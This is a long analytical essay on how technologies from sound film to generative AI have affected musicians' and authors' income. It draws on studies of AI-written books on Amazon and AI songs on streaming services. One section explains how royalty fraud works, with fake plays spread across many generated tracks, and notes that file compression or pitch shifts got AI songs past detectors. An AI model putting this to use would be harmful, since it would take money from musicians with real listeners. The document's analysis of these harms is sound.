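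Paid sessions = number of recordings × players per recording

Suppose advertisers commission 1,000 jingles a year and each employs 12 players, which makes 12,000 paid sessions (the figures are invented). If synthesisers reduce the number of players per jingle to two, advertisers would have to commission 6,000 jingles a year to provide as many sessions as before. Even then, most of the work would go to people who play keyboards.

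Evidence about recording sessions is mostly anecdotal. The record producer Arif Mardin, quoted by Sound On Sound, said in 1987 that machines had got rid of "some marginal musicians" who played terribly and wasted expensive studio time. Mardin was one of the people who paid for that studio time, and the musicians might have disagreed with him.

Examples of the new work that synthesisers created are easier to find. David Borden, who led a synthesiser group, spent about a morning making sounds for *The Exorcist* and received a few thousand dollars for three minutes of music. In the 1980s a few people who understood Yamaha's complicated DX7 synthesiser made a living creating sounds for other musicians. Donna Summer's "I Feel Love", a 1977 hit made almost entirely with a Moog, influenced a great deal of later dance music.

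Drum machines went further, repeating a pattern in perfect time without a player, though somebody still had to program it. Roland sold only about 12,000 TR-808 drum machines before it stopped making them in 1983, partly because they didn't sound much like real drums. Second-hand ones were cheap, and producers of hip hop, house and techno came to like their odd sounds. A session drummer in 1980 would have found it very hard to foresee this or plan a career around it.

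### What streaming changed

Streaming made recordings cheap to deliver but did not change how musicians made them. When Spotify launched in 2008, the industry had been shrinking for nearly a decade. File sharing let people take music for free, and download shops let them buy one song instead of a whole album. Revenue from recorded music fell by about 40 percent between 1999 and 2014, according to IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide. Revenue passed its old peak around 2021 and reached $29.6 billion in 2024. But American consumer prices rose by nearly 90 percent between 1999 and 2024, so after inflation the industry was still well below its old size.

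In a 2015 study, the economists Aguiar and Waldfogel found that streaming reduced piracy but also replaced sales, with every 137 plays on Spotify displacing the sale of one track. At 0.7 cents per play, those plays brought in about 96 cents, compared with about 82 cents for the sale. They concluded that streaming left the industry's revenue roughly unchanged at the time.

The number of recordings grew greatly. At the end of 2023, when song generators had just reached the public, the data company Luminate counted 184 million tracks on streaming services. About 86 percent had 1,000 plays or fewer that year, and a quarter had none. Most musicians therefore had trouble getting heard long before they faced competition from AI.

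Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2022 that the most popular 0.4 percent of artists received more than 60 percent of streams. Record sales had always favoured a few stars too, so streaming may not have caused this inequality. The Authority calculated that an artist could expect about £12,000 from 12 million British streams, or about £1 per thousand. British session players fared worse in the change to streaming than featured artists. They received a share of the licence fees when radio stations played their recordings, but usually nothing when people streamed them.

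Musicians who earned less from records could try to earn more from concerts. Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen (2012) found that file sharing reduced album sales but increased demand for concerts, especially for less famous artists, perhaps because more people had heard of them. This is good evidence that free recordings can advertise concerts. But concert income is also very concentrated. The economist Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1 percent of performers took 26 percent of concert revenue in 1982 and 56 percent in 2003, before streaming began.

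### How a song generator differs

| Technology | What became cheap | Who lost work or income | Where new work appeared | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound film | Using one performance in every cinema | Cinema players | Film studios and, in Britain, dance bands | Most US jobs went within about five years and had not returned by 1950 |
| Records on radio | Filling airtime without live players | Radio musicians | Recording studios and free concerts | Several decades, partly because British unions delayed it |
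| Synthesisers and drum machines | Supplying many instruments with one player | Some session players | Programming, production and new genres | More than a decade after 1969 |
| Streaming | Delivering any recording to anyone | Musicians who relied on record sales | Concerts and independent releases | About 20 years before revenue passed its old peak, ignoring inflation |

Every technology in the table still needed new music from people. Films needed scores, radio stations and Spotify needed recordings, and a synthesiser needed somebody to write a tune and play it. So even when a machine cut the number of people involved in each performance or recording, growth elsewhere could create work for others.

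A song generator such as Suno can write and perform a whole song from a one-sentence request. These songs employ no session players, so making more of them creates no session work. Somebody still has to make the request, but that takes little time. If a band and its engineer together spend 100 hours on a song, and a user spends five minutes generating one, it would take 1,200 generated songs to provide as many hours of human work. Much of that work would be unpaid, since most of Suno's users make songs for fun.

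The usual reply is that prompting and editing are a new kind of playing. Musicians wrongly said that synthesiser players only pressed buttons. Someone who writes her own lyrics, generates forty versions of a song, keeps the chorus from one and records new vocals does much of a record producer's work. She may also find a use for the AI that its makers never intended, as the owners of second-hand drum machines did.

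This is a fair description of that user, but not of everyone who uses the software. A Moog made no melody until somebody chose the notes, whereas a generator will produce a whole song from just the prompt "sad country song about a dog". The button marked "Jascha Heifetz" was a joke about people who didn't understand the synthesiser, but it describes the simplest way to use a song generator quite well. Whether users are playing an instrument depends on how many of the musical decisions they make themselves, and they can get a finished song while making almost none.

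Even if prompting is a form of playing, it may not pay as well as playing a synthesiser did in 1969. Synthesiser players could charge for their work then partly because few people owned the equipment or knew how to operate it, whereas millions of people can write a prompt.

Petrillo's complaint fits generative models better than it fitted records. A radio station that played a band's record replaced the band with a recording of its own performance, while a model that has learned from the band's records can supply new songs in the same style. The royalty fund paid musicians who had lost work without anyone having to establish whose record had replaced whom. A similar approach would be useful with AI, since it is very hard to tell which recordings contributed to a generated song.

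A strike would be harder to win today, though. In 1942 the record companies could survive on old recordings for a while, but they eventually needed new ones. A company with a trained model can keep generating new songs without any musicians. A strike would hurt it only later, if it needed new recordings to improve the model or keep up with changing tastes.

### When the craft recovers and the players don't

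The British union had nearly 50 percent more members in 1954 than in 1924, which fits the optimists' account quite well. But that growth took three decades, and the figures do not show how many of the new members had ever played in a cinema. A violinist who lost her cinema job at 40 in 1929 would have been 65 by 1954. She might have joined a dance band or given up music.

Film music has flourished since. Orchestras record scores that reach far larger audiences than any cinema orchestra did, and composers can write for those players in ways they couldn't when every town had a different band. But this came too late for most of America's theatre musicians, who had already lost their jobs by 1932, the year John Williams, who wrote the music for *Star Wars*, was born.

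## What happened when AI text entered the book market

Nobody counts novelists the way musicians' unions counted their members, but researchers can use Amazon's sales records, because AI-written books have been on sale there alongside human ones since about 2023. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* puts the number of new e-books on Amazon at between 80,000 and 100,000 a month in 2020. The number rose to about 120,000 by late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and about 300,000 by late 2025.

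Self-publishing is the main route for AI-written books, since no editor has to accept them first. According to *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon limits self-published authors to three titles a day, which still allows more than a thousand a year. Authors have to tell Amazon if they used AI to generate the text, but Amazon doesn't tell its customers.

### How well the AI books sold

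Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether readers ignore these books. They chose self-published genre fiction, such as romance and thrillers, because its readers want a steady supply of new books with familiar plots. They took self-published e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluded those that never reached the top 1.5 million in Amazon's sales ranking, and drew a random sample of 14,419 that matched the mix of genres. About 60 percent were romances. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales figures through June 2026.

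The researchers obtained the full texts by writing to authors, borrowing from libraries and buying copies. They ran every chapter through Pangram, software that estimates whether a person or a model wrote a passage, and scored each book by the share of passages that Pangram did not label human-written. They counted a score above 25 percent as "substantial" AI text.

| | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% by early sales |
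|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Light AI text (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | About 17% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

On these figures, the average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none. But the table combines launch periods from more than three years, during which the share of sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from almost none in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share going to books with no AI text fell from nearly all to about 60 percent.

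AI books also reached the top ranks. For each genre and week, Chakrabarty and colleagues listed the 25 highest-ranked books in their sample. By the second quarter of 2026, books with at least some AI text held roughly 40 percent of these places, and books with substantial AI text made up 31 percent of new entrants. Because the lists include only books in the sample, getting onto them is much easier than getting onto Amazon's own bestseller charts.

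### Why revenue per book fell

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the number of selling books grew 19.2-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell to about 46 percent of its starting level. Falling prices can't explain the drop, because the number of copies sold grew only 7.3-fold, which means readers were paying about a fifth more per copy.

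However, much of the drop could come from the sample containing no books from before 2023. This means every book in the first quarter was new, while most books in the last quarter were not.

Suppose that in a market without AI, authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. A researcher who counts only books released since the start of 2023 sees 100 books in the first quarter, earning $1,000 each. By the thirteenth quarter, the researcher is counting 1,300 books. The 100 new ones earn a total of $100,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $240,000, an average of about $262 per book. Average revenue per book has fallen by 74 percent, although no author is doing worse.

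Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, counting only each book's pre-orders and its sales in the first 90 days after release, so that novels from 2023 and 2025 were compared at the same age. Among books that sold at least one copy, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for those from 2023 in six of the eight genres.

That average could have fallen only because it now included many AI books that sold poorly. So the researchers repeated the comparison using only books with no AI text, and revenue per book fell in seven of the eight genres. This is the paper's strongest evidence that human authors lost income. It is less dramatic than the 46 percent figure, and revenue per book rose for 2024 releases before falling for 2025 releases.

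### What else could explain it

AI books were not randomly assigned to genres, so something else may have lowered authors' revenue. Amazon might have changed how it recommends or advertises books, which the researchers couldn't observe. More people may also have started writing novels without AI, and beginners usually sell fewer copies.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that authors lost most where AI books were most common, which is their best evidence against blaming a general slump in reading. Revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35 percent in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre group that AI text reached latest and least. A general slump would probably have hurt those authors too. But this is only one of eight genre groups, and a new craze for fantasy could have raised its revenue whatever was happening in the others.

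The researchers also found that books with no AI text held about 88 percent of the top-25 places where AI books were rarest and about 63 percent where AI books were most common. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because books with AI text will usually fill more of the 25 places when they make up a larger share of the candidates.

The results for Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book borrowing service, fit the idea of a shared royalty pool. Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than books with substantial AI text, but the gap was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more books are available on the service. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that each new AI book there competes for the same borrowing. Subscribers may also be more willing to try an unknown author, since a bad book wastes only their time. The study can't determine how much the pool paid anyone, because its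 data don't separate borrowing from buying and it calculates revenue by multiplying copies by price.

### Whether the detector can be trusted

These results depend on how well Pangram distinguishes AI text from human text. In published tests, it wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of human texts. If the same rate applies to each passage of a novel with 200 passages, and the errors are independent, a writer who never used AI has about an 8 percent chance of at least one false flag. One flag is enough to put her book in the "light" group, so some books in that group may be written entirely by humans. Her book would need more than 50 false flags to reach the "substantial" group, which is very unlikely unless the software consistently misclassifies her style.

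The choice of 25 percent as the cutoff doesn't matter much either. At a cutoff of 10 percent, the AI group contains 24.9 percent of books and earns 15.2 percent of revenue; at 50 percent, it contains 15.0 percent of books and earns 7.1 percent of revenue. However, Pangram analyzes only the wording, so a novelist who gets her plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence herself counts as having used no AI.

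In a second study, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), the economists Reimers and Waldfogel ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 e-books of every kind. It flagged almost none of those from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have generated a book. If Pangram often misclassified human prose as AI-generated, it would have flagged many of these older books too.

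The flagged share of new releases then rose to 30 percent during 2023 and 45 percent during 2024, and passed 60 percent during 2025. This matches the growth in releases. If people had kept publishing 120,000 books a month without AI, 60 percent of a monthly total of 300,000 would have used it.

The share is much higher than the 20 percent that Chakrabarty and colleagues found, mainly because the studies counted different things. Reimers and Waldfogel included books that never sold a copy, counted any book with AI text in its preview, and covered nonfiction, where AI is more common than in novels. Between 2022 and 2025, peak monthly releases of travel books grew ninefold. Rogelberg cites a report by Originality.AI, which sells its own detector, that flagged 63 percent of more than 2,000 recent books on religion.

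### Who made the AI books

Many author names released books with substantial AI text, and some released far more than others. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 names for up to a year after their first such book, and 385 released another. Of those, 287 published more books per month than before. That number probably overstates AI's effect on working writers, because some names were new to the sample, and any later book from them counted as an increase. The most productive quarter of the 385 released about 60 percent of the further AI books, and a few names released dozens in a year.

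Some authors made money by selling many copies of a few books rather than by publishing more. The paper mentions an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or fewer than 250 per book. In the sample, the most successful book with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000. The highest-earning author name brought in $1.7 million from eight books, as the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also notes. These sums are what customers paid, before Amazon's commission.

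Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI changed this market through scale, not quality. That describes the average AI book well, but the top earners must have offered something readers wanted. It is hard to say how much of that came from a model. A novel with 30 percent AI text is mostly a person's writing, and that person may also have planned the story, thrown away weak chapters and known what fans of the genre like.

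### Phrases from other books

The researchers looked for one feature that successful AI books share. They measured how much of each book's text consisted of rare expressions, defined as those of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

| Group of 200 books | Average share of text made up of rare expressions found in other books |
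|---|---|
| Highest-earning books with substantial AI text | 41.6% |
| Highest-earning self-published books with no AI text | 37.2% |
| Fiction that won or was nominated for major literary awards | 19.1% |

Among the AI books, the share was 7.6 percentage points higher for every tenfold increase in revenue. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no clear link with revenue among the books without AI text, although the difference between the two patterns was only marginally significant.

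Successful AI books may get some of their appeal by recombining distinctive language from earlier books. The measure can't show that a model copied any particular book, and some of the matching books may themselves be machine-written. In the table, the gap between genre fiction and literary fiction is much bigger than the gap between AI and human genre fiction. Self-published bestsellers seem to share many phrases, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

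The sales figures matter more to copyright lawyers than the phrases do, because they are the kind of evidence of market dilution that the authors suing Meta lacked. But the figures don't distinguish the harm caused by training on copyrighted books from the harm that a model trained on other texts would have caused.

### The cancelled novel *Shy Girl*

The problem also reached traditional publishers, even though their editors decide what to accept. In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman whose captor makes her live as his pet. It received good early reviews and thousands of ratings on the readers' website Goodreads, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette, one of the largest publishers, acquired it, released it in Britain and planned an American edition for May 2026.

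Readers had begun to suspect that AI had written Ballard's horror novel. In March 2026 The New York Times showed Hachette evidence for this, and a day later Hachette cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one. Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Ballard denies using AI and says an editor she hired used it. If she is right, authors may not know how much of their own books AI wrote.

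The case suggests that human origin has commercial value, at least to a publisher with a reputation to protect. It is weaker evidence that readers value it, since many had enjoyed the book before the accusations spread. Readers on Amazon seldom get the chance to object to AI text. None of the 14,419 novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample disclosed whether they contained any, so their sales can't show how many customers would have refused to buy a novel labelled as containing it.

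### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel were mainly interested in readers. Waldfogel had helped develop the idea of the random long tail, so it was natural to ask whether a tripling of new books had produced unexpected successes, as the growth in new recordings had in music.

The study lacked sales figures for most books, so it used the number of customer ratings as a measure of how many people had read each one. For newer books, it estimated how many ratings each would have after six years. Books with AI text had 61 percent fewer expected ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average score was about 0.2 stars lower. The gap in readership narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

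More than half of this gap came from differences between the authors who used AI and those who didn't. Among authors whose first book appeared after 2022, over 40 percent of releases contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent for established authors. Authors who had sold well before ChatGPT were the least likely to use AI. Even when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the ones with AI text attracted fewer readers.

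In categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most-read new books each month were no more popular than before, but books further down the list were more popular. The extra releases gave readers more moderately popular books but apparently no more hits, and most of the gain from a random long tail should come from hits. The AI novels that earned hundreds of thousands of dollars are consistent with this, because an AI book can reach the top without making the top any better if it replaces an equally popular human one.

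To put a value on the extra choice, Reimers and Waldfogel used a standard economic model of how people choose between products. In its simplest version:

Value to readers = ln(1 + total appeal of all the books), multiplied by a constant

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a book's appeal is the number of people who buy it divided by the number who buy nothing. In an invented example, 500 out of 1,000 people buy a human-written book and 500 buy nothing. The total appeal is 1, so the value is ln(1 + 1), or 0.693. If AI books then add 0.1 to the total appeal, the value rises to ln(2.1), or 0.742, which is 7 percent more.

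In the same model, people now divide between human books, AI books and nothing in the ratio 1 to 0.1 to 1. Of 1,000 people, about 476 buy a human book, 48 buy an AI book and 476 buy nothing. Readers gain 7 percent, and human authors lose nearly 5 percent of their customers. In their full version, Reimers and Waldfogel assume that books compete more closely with each other than with other ways of spending time or money, so AI books would draw more of their customers from other books.

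They estimated that AI books raised the value of new releases to readers by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure could be from 3.2 to 9.8 percent, depending on how interchangeable books are. A revised version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain only as modest. In either version, the gain is small for a market in which the number of new titles tripled.

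### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that AI books sell less than human-written ones on average, that the gap or its effects have changed quickly, and that a minority of AI books reach a sizeable audience. They disagree about what happened to human authors.

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were already active. In eight narrow categories, such as detective stories with female sleuths, authors who had started between 2010 and 2022 released books at a steady rate until mid-2023 and then released more. In the revised version of the paper, they add that these authors' output of books without AI text stayed stable.

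But an author can keep publishing while earning less, and may even publish more because each book brings in less. Counting releases would therefore miss the loss that Chakrabarty and colleagues describe, just as counting union members did not show that the violinist was getting half as many sessions.

Studies still disagree about how human-written books are faring. Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books from 2025 were attracting about as many readers per title as earlier ones, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels without AI text were earning less. The first result covers every kind of book but relies on projecting six years of ratings from a few months of data. The second uses recorded sales but covers only self-published genre fiction. The recorded sales are better evidence about genre novelists' income, but weak evidence about historians or cookery writers. Both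 studies rely on Pangram, so if it is unreliable, they would share the same errors.

### A website that removed its AI articles

AI text has only become more common in the book market, so it is difficult to separate its effects from other changes over the same years. On Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish analyses of companies for about 20 million users, AI text spread and then mostly disappeared. *The AI Content Problem*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a study by Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou of about 76,000 of the site's articles.

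The share of articles written with AI, estimated using detection software, rose from 1.6 percent to 13.5 percent after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 the company declared that using AI amounted to plagiarism and enforced a ban, and the share fell steeply. Contributors who had adopted AI published 33.1 percent more articles than those who had not, and this increase also reversed after the ban. An unrelated cause, such as a livelier stock market, would not explain why the increase ended when the site banned AI. However, the ban is an imperfect experiment because some contributors may have left or learned to hide their use of AI.

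The AI articles were less useful to investors. In the ten minutes after a human-written article appeared, trading in the company's shares was 15.6 percent higher than in the ten minutes before. For AI articles, the increase was 8.0 percent. Readers commented less on AI articles, and editors picked them out less often. As with books, the results depended on who used the tool. AI articles by contributors with at least 18 months on the site moved the market more than those by people who joined just after ChatGPT's release.

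Investors as a whole still seem to have benefited. With AI, contributors wrote about more companies, especially small ones that nobody had covered. The share of companies with any coverage rose from about 40 percent to 47 percent. These companies' stocks became 5 to 6 percent easier to trade, by the researchers' measure, and prices reflected news sooner.

A mediocre article about a company is valuable to an investor when it is the only one. The same could be true of a guidebook to a town that no publisher would cover. Romance readers already have more novels than they could finish in a lifetime, so one more mediocre novel adds very little for them, though it may still take a sale from another author.

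## What happened when AI songs entered streaming services

By the middle of 2026, novels with substantial AI text made up about a fifth of sales in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample. Far more AI songs have reached streaming services, but people hardly play them. The services record every play, so the gap between how many AI songs there are and how much people listen to them is easy to measure, though harder to explain.

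### How many songs arrive

Deezer, a French streaming service, began scanning new music for AI in January 2025. It was then receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (*AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, Deezer, 2026). The number had passed 50,000 by November (Deezer, 2025). In October 2026 it was nearly 90,000, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

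Deezer's software looks for traces that generators leave in the sound, which people generally can't hear. Deezer estimates that it misses about two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in every 10,000 human ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than nine of 90,000 human tracks, so such errors can't explain the daily count. The software looks only for tracks that came entirely from a generator, so it usually doesn't flag a song in which a person sings over a generated backing.

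Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) tested several AI-music detectors in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* and found that only versions of Deezer's were accurate. But compressing the file or shifting its pitch could get an AI song past even those, until the researchers retrained the detector on altered songs.

Apple Music has its own detector. Oliver Schusser, who runs the service, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks it receives are "100% AI" but that they account for less than 0.5 percent of listening (AppleInsider, *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*). He said the detector can also identify which model made a song. Apple's public description of the detector, in *Measuring Impact*, doesn't include error rates.

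SubmitHub, a company that helps musicians send songs to playlists and blogs, analysed more than a million tracks released in July 2026. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) reports that 23.2 percent were fully AI-generated and another 15.3 percent contained AI-generated sound that people had modified. But 31 percent of the songs SubmitHub identified as AI-generated had been submitted as not AI-generated. MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* suggests that either some musicians are too ashamed to admit using AI or the detector flags too many songs. If all the denials were true, and equally common across the whole sample, the share of music involving AI would fall from 38.5 percent to about 27 percent.

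### How little people play them

Wu and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of listening, using a list of almost all the tracks on Spotify, the largest streaming service, with their play counts. The pirate library Anna's Archive had published the list. They looked up the same recordings on Deezer, which labels albums containing AI tracks, and found matches for 40.7 million of the roughly 53 million tracks released since the start of 2024. Most of the others came from countries where Deezer isn't available, such as India and Russia. The study can't independently check the accuracy of Deezer's detector because it relies on Deezer's labels.

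| | Fully AI-generated share of new music | AI share of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, 2026 | More than 50% on peak days | 1–3% of streams, including fraudulent ones |
| Apple Music, 2026 | More than a third | Less than 0.5% |
| Spotify, from Wu and colleagues | About 40% in one week of November 2025 | About 0.3% of royalties, January to May 2026 |
| SubmitHub's sample, July 2026 | 23.2% | Not measured |

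Between January and May 2026, 92.7 percent of AI tracks on Spotify had fewer than 1,000 plays, compared with 67.5 percent of human-made tracks. Human-made tracks were ten times as likely to reach 100,000 plays and about a hundred times as likely to reach ten million.

AI songs' share of listening looks higher on Deezer than on the other services, but up to 85 percent of Deezer's AI-track streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that is still true, real people playing AI songs account for only about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams on Deezer. The three services have different rules and measure different things, but each figure is below half a percent.

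Even so, many people have come across an AI song. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none.

The 57 percent figure is compatible with very little listening to AI songs. Suppose three in every 1,000 tracks that people save are AI-generated, spread evenly across their playlists. The chance that someone with 280 saved tracks has at least one AI-generated track is then 1 − 0.997^280, or 57 percent.

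### How the fraud works

Anyone who can fake plays can take money from a royalty pool at the expense of musicians with real listeners. Wu and colleagues estimate that a track with 6,000 plays a month earns about $200 a year, or roughly 0.28 cents per play. At that rate, a fraudster who generated 1,000 songs and used fake accounts to play each one 5,000 times a month would earn about $14,000 a month from five million plays.

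Five million plays of one song by an unknown singer would look suspicious, but a fraudster could spread them over a thousand songs, which at 5,000 plays each could pass for the work of many minor musicians. AI song generators make this much easier because the fraudster no longer needs to find a thousand recordings. He still can't spread the plays too thinly, because Spotify pays nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year.

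Deezer excludes plays it identifies as fake when it calculates royalties. Apple removes an AI-generated song if most of its plays are fake, after a person has reviewed the case. Apple says fake plays make up well below 1 percent of plays on its service.

Deezer's figures don't establish its conclusion that fraud is the main reason people upload fully AI-generated tracks. The 85 percent is a share of plays, and a few large operations could be responsible for most of them. Deezer also says most of the AI tracks it receives are never played, even by bots.

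Uploading songs in bulk can make money without fraud. An annual subscription to the song generator Suno costs about $100 and allows roughly 6,000 songs. Several distributors, the companies that deliver music to streaming services, would release all of them for an annual fee of $26 or less. That is about two cents per song, and one song played 6,000 times a month would earn more than all 6,000 songs cost.

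Wu and colleagues' figures imply that Spotify had about 8.5 million AI tracks that earned about $13.4 million in five months. The average was about $1.60 per track, or 75 times the two cents, but more than nine in ten tracks earned nothing. Some of the money may have come from fake plays. The uploader is relying on chance and needs only an occasional hit.

Only 2.7 percent of AI acts release more than 30 tracks a month, but by October 2025 they were producing most of the new AI music. One act had uploaded more than 60,000 tracks. Some acts also released songs in a very wide range of genres, apparently in the hope of a hit.

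Distributors could stop some of this, since almost all music from outside the big labels passes through them. Wu and colleagues sent eight AI songs to each of 11 distributors. Five of the distributors officially refuse AI music, but none of the five identified any song as AI-generated, and four approved all eight.

### The AI songs that found an audience

About 17 AI tracks had at least ten million plays each on Spotify in the first five months of 2026, based on percentages from Wu and colleagues. Smaller successes were fairly common. In the latest month of their data, AI acts released about 8,500 tracks that reached 6,000 plays a month. People released about 72,000 such tracks in an average month of late 2025. So AI may have produced roughly one in ten of the songs that earn at least $200 a year, even though it earned only 0.3 percent of royalties. Human hits must be much bigger on average,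 and older human music still gets many plays.

A first big hit also did less for an AI act's later songs than for a human musician's. The median number of plays per day was 16 times higher for human musicians' later tracks than for their earlier ones, but only five times higher for AI acts. One possible reason, which Barmack (2026) suggests in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, is that fans fall in love with artists as well as songs. But Spotify's recommendations could also have widened the difference if the service promoted a human musician's next release more strongly than an AI act's.

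*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) notes that AI songs had reached charts in Europe by 2025. The Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA) runs a chart that only AI songs can enter. SIQA (2026) reports that an artist signed to Warner Music held first place for 14 weeks, and that the rappers Tyga and Fenix Flexin also appeared. The chart received only 1,743 submissions over 20 weeks, so first place there is weak evidence of popularity elsewhere. SIQA says 86 percent of submissions involved meaningful creative work by a person, so many of them would differ from the fully generated tracks that Deezer counts.

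Most AI acts seem to be newcomers. Of the roughly 371,000 that Wu and colleagues identified, about 266,000 had released only AI music. Another 69,000 had released both AI and human-made music, and 36,000 had switched completely to AI after making music themselves.

### What the services have done

| Service | Response up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels AI albums and keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of recommendations and its own playlists |
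| Spotify | Puts a badge on artists whose public identity is AI-generated, and leaves them out of recommendations by default |
| Apple Music | Requires labels and distributors to disclose AI use, with a "Made With AI" label for listeners due by the end of the year |
| Tidal | Pays no royalties for AI songs |
| Bandcamp and Beatport | Ban AI-generated music |

Deezer has restricted AI music further over time. It stopped offering high-resolution versions of AI songs in April 2026, as TechRadar's *Every label in the world is delivering AI* reports. In July it announced that it would delete AI tracks linked to fraud and any that nobody had played for six months, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. It also promised to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI music from search results.

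Spotify's AI Persona badge began appearing in mid-September. It applies to the name and pictures on an artist's profile, not to the music. Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* explains that an artist with the badge may release music made entirely by people. A songwriter who performs behind a realistic AI-generated face can therefore lose recommendations for songs she wrote and played herself, while someone who uploads only generated songs under her own name and photograph can avoid the badge. Artists can disclose how they used AI in a song through a separate Spotify system, AI Credits.

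Artists can declare themselves AI personas. Spotify also reviews profiles and lets artists appeal. It can still recommend AI personas to someone who follows one.

Apple's system depends more on what suppliers tell it. Suppliers must now disclose when AI created "a material portion" of the content, according to *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026). Indicator's *You may be listening to AI music without knowing it* compares labelling on most streaming services to relying on a scout's honour. Wu and colleagues' test showed that distributors often can't tell whether AI was used, although Apple could check their answers against its own detector.

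Record companies have also started working with companies that make AI music generators. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) cites an alliance between Universal Music Group and Stability AI to develop professional music-making tools. Such a deal gives a label some influence over how its partner's tools work, but it doesn't stop anyone from uploading songs made with another company's tools.

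### Whom exclusion protects

In *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, Geudens (2026) argues that keeping AI artists out of recommendations protects a class of producers rather than listeners' taste. He points out that recommender systems already learn from what people skip and save. If everyone skips a song after seven seconds, the software can stop recommending it, whoever made it. Services can also refuse to pay for fake plays and treat thousands of near-identical uploads as spam. He also argues that an AI label isn't measuring quality if people need it to know they should dislike a song.

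This works well for a song that enough people have already heard, but a recommender has little data on a new track. If a service played 30 seconds of each of 90,000 new AI tracks to 100 subscribers, the trials would take up 75,000 hours of listening every day.

A limit on uploads might solve that problem without a rule about AI. Human musicians release about one track a month on average, so a limit of 30 a month would affect very few of them, but it would restrict the acts that produce most AI music. One person could evade the limit, though, by uploading under many names.

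Listeners' preferences also give Geudens some support. In the 2026 Deezer and Ipsos survey, 72 percent of people who use streaming services wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music, but only 41 percent wanted to filter it out. A label with an optional filter would fit those answers better than excluding the music for everyone. Still, some people care who made a song even though they can't hear the difference, and there is no reason to give that preference less weight than one about how music sounds.

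### Why people play so few AI songs

Deezer credits its own measures with keeping listening to AI music low. But Apple reports that AI music makes up less than 0.5 percent of listening, and 凤凰网's *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says Apple neither hides AI songs nor ranks them lower. Wu and colleagues also measured plays on Spotify before it began excluding AI songs from recommendations. So a formal ban on recommending AI songs can't fully explain the low listening.

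AI songs were rare in Spotify's recommendations even without a formal ban. Wu and colleagues mapped 3.5 billion links between tracks, each showing that Spotify had recommended one track to someone who had played another. AI tracks made up 5.1 percent of the catalogue but only 1.2 percent of the tracks in this network. The network contains many older songs, so it is fairer to compare only music released since 2024. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, AI tracks made up about a fifth of the recent music in the catalogue and 6 percent of the recent tracks in the network.

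Spotify's recommendations also kept AI songs somewhat separate from human-made ones. For 84 percent of human-made tracks, Spotify recommended no AI tracks, while nearly 40 percent of the recommendations from AI tracks led to other AI tracks. A listener who started only with human-made songs would therefore rarely come across an AI song.

But a streaming service may recommend few AI songs because listeners have ignored them. A small difference in taste can then grow into a large difference in plays. Suppose listeners finish 50 percent of the human songs they try and 40 percent of the AI songs, and each week the service recommends a song in proportion to how many people finished it the week before. After ten weeks, a human song gets about nine times as many plays as an AI song that started with the same number, because (0.5 ÷ 0.4)^10 is about 9.3.

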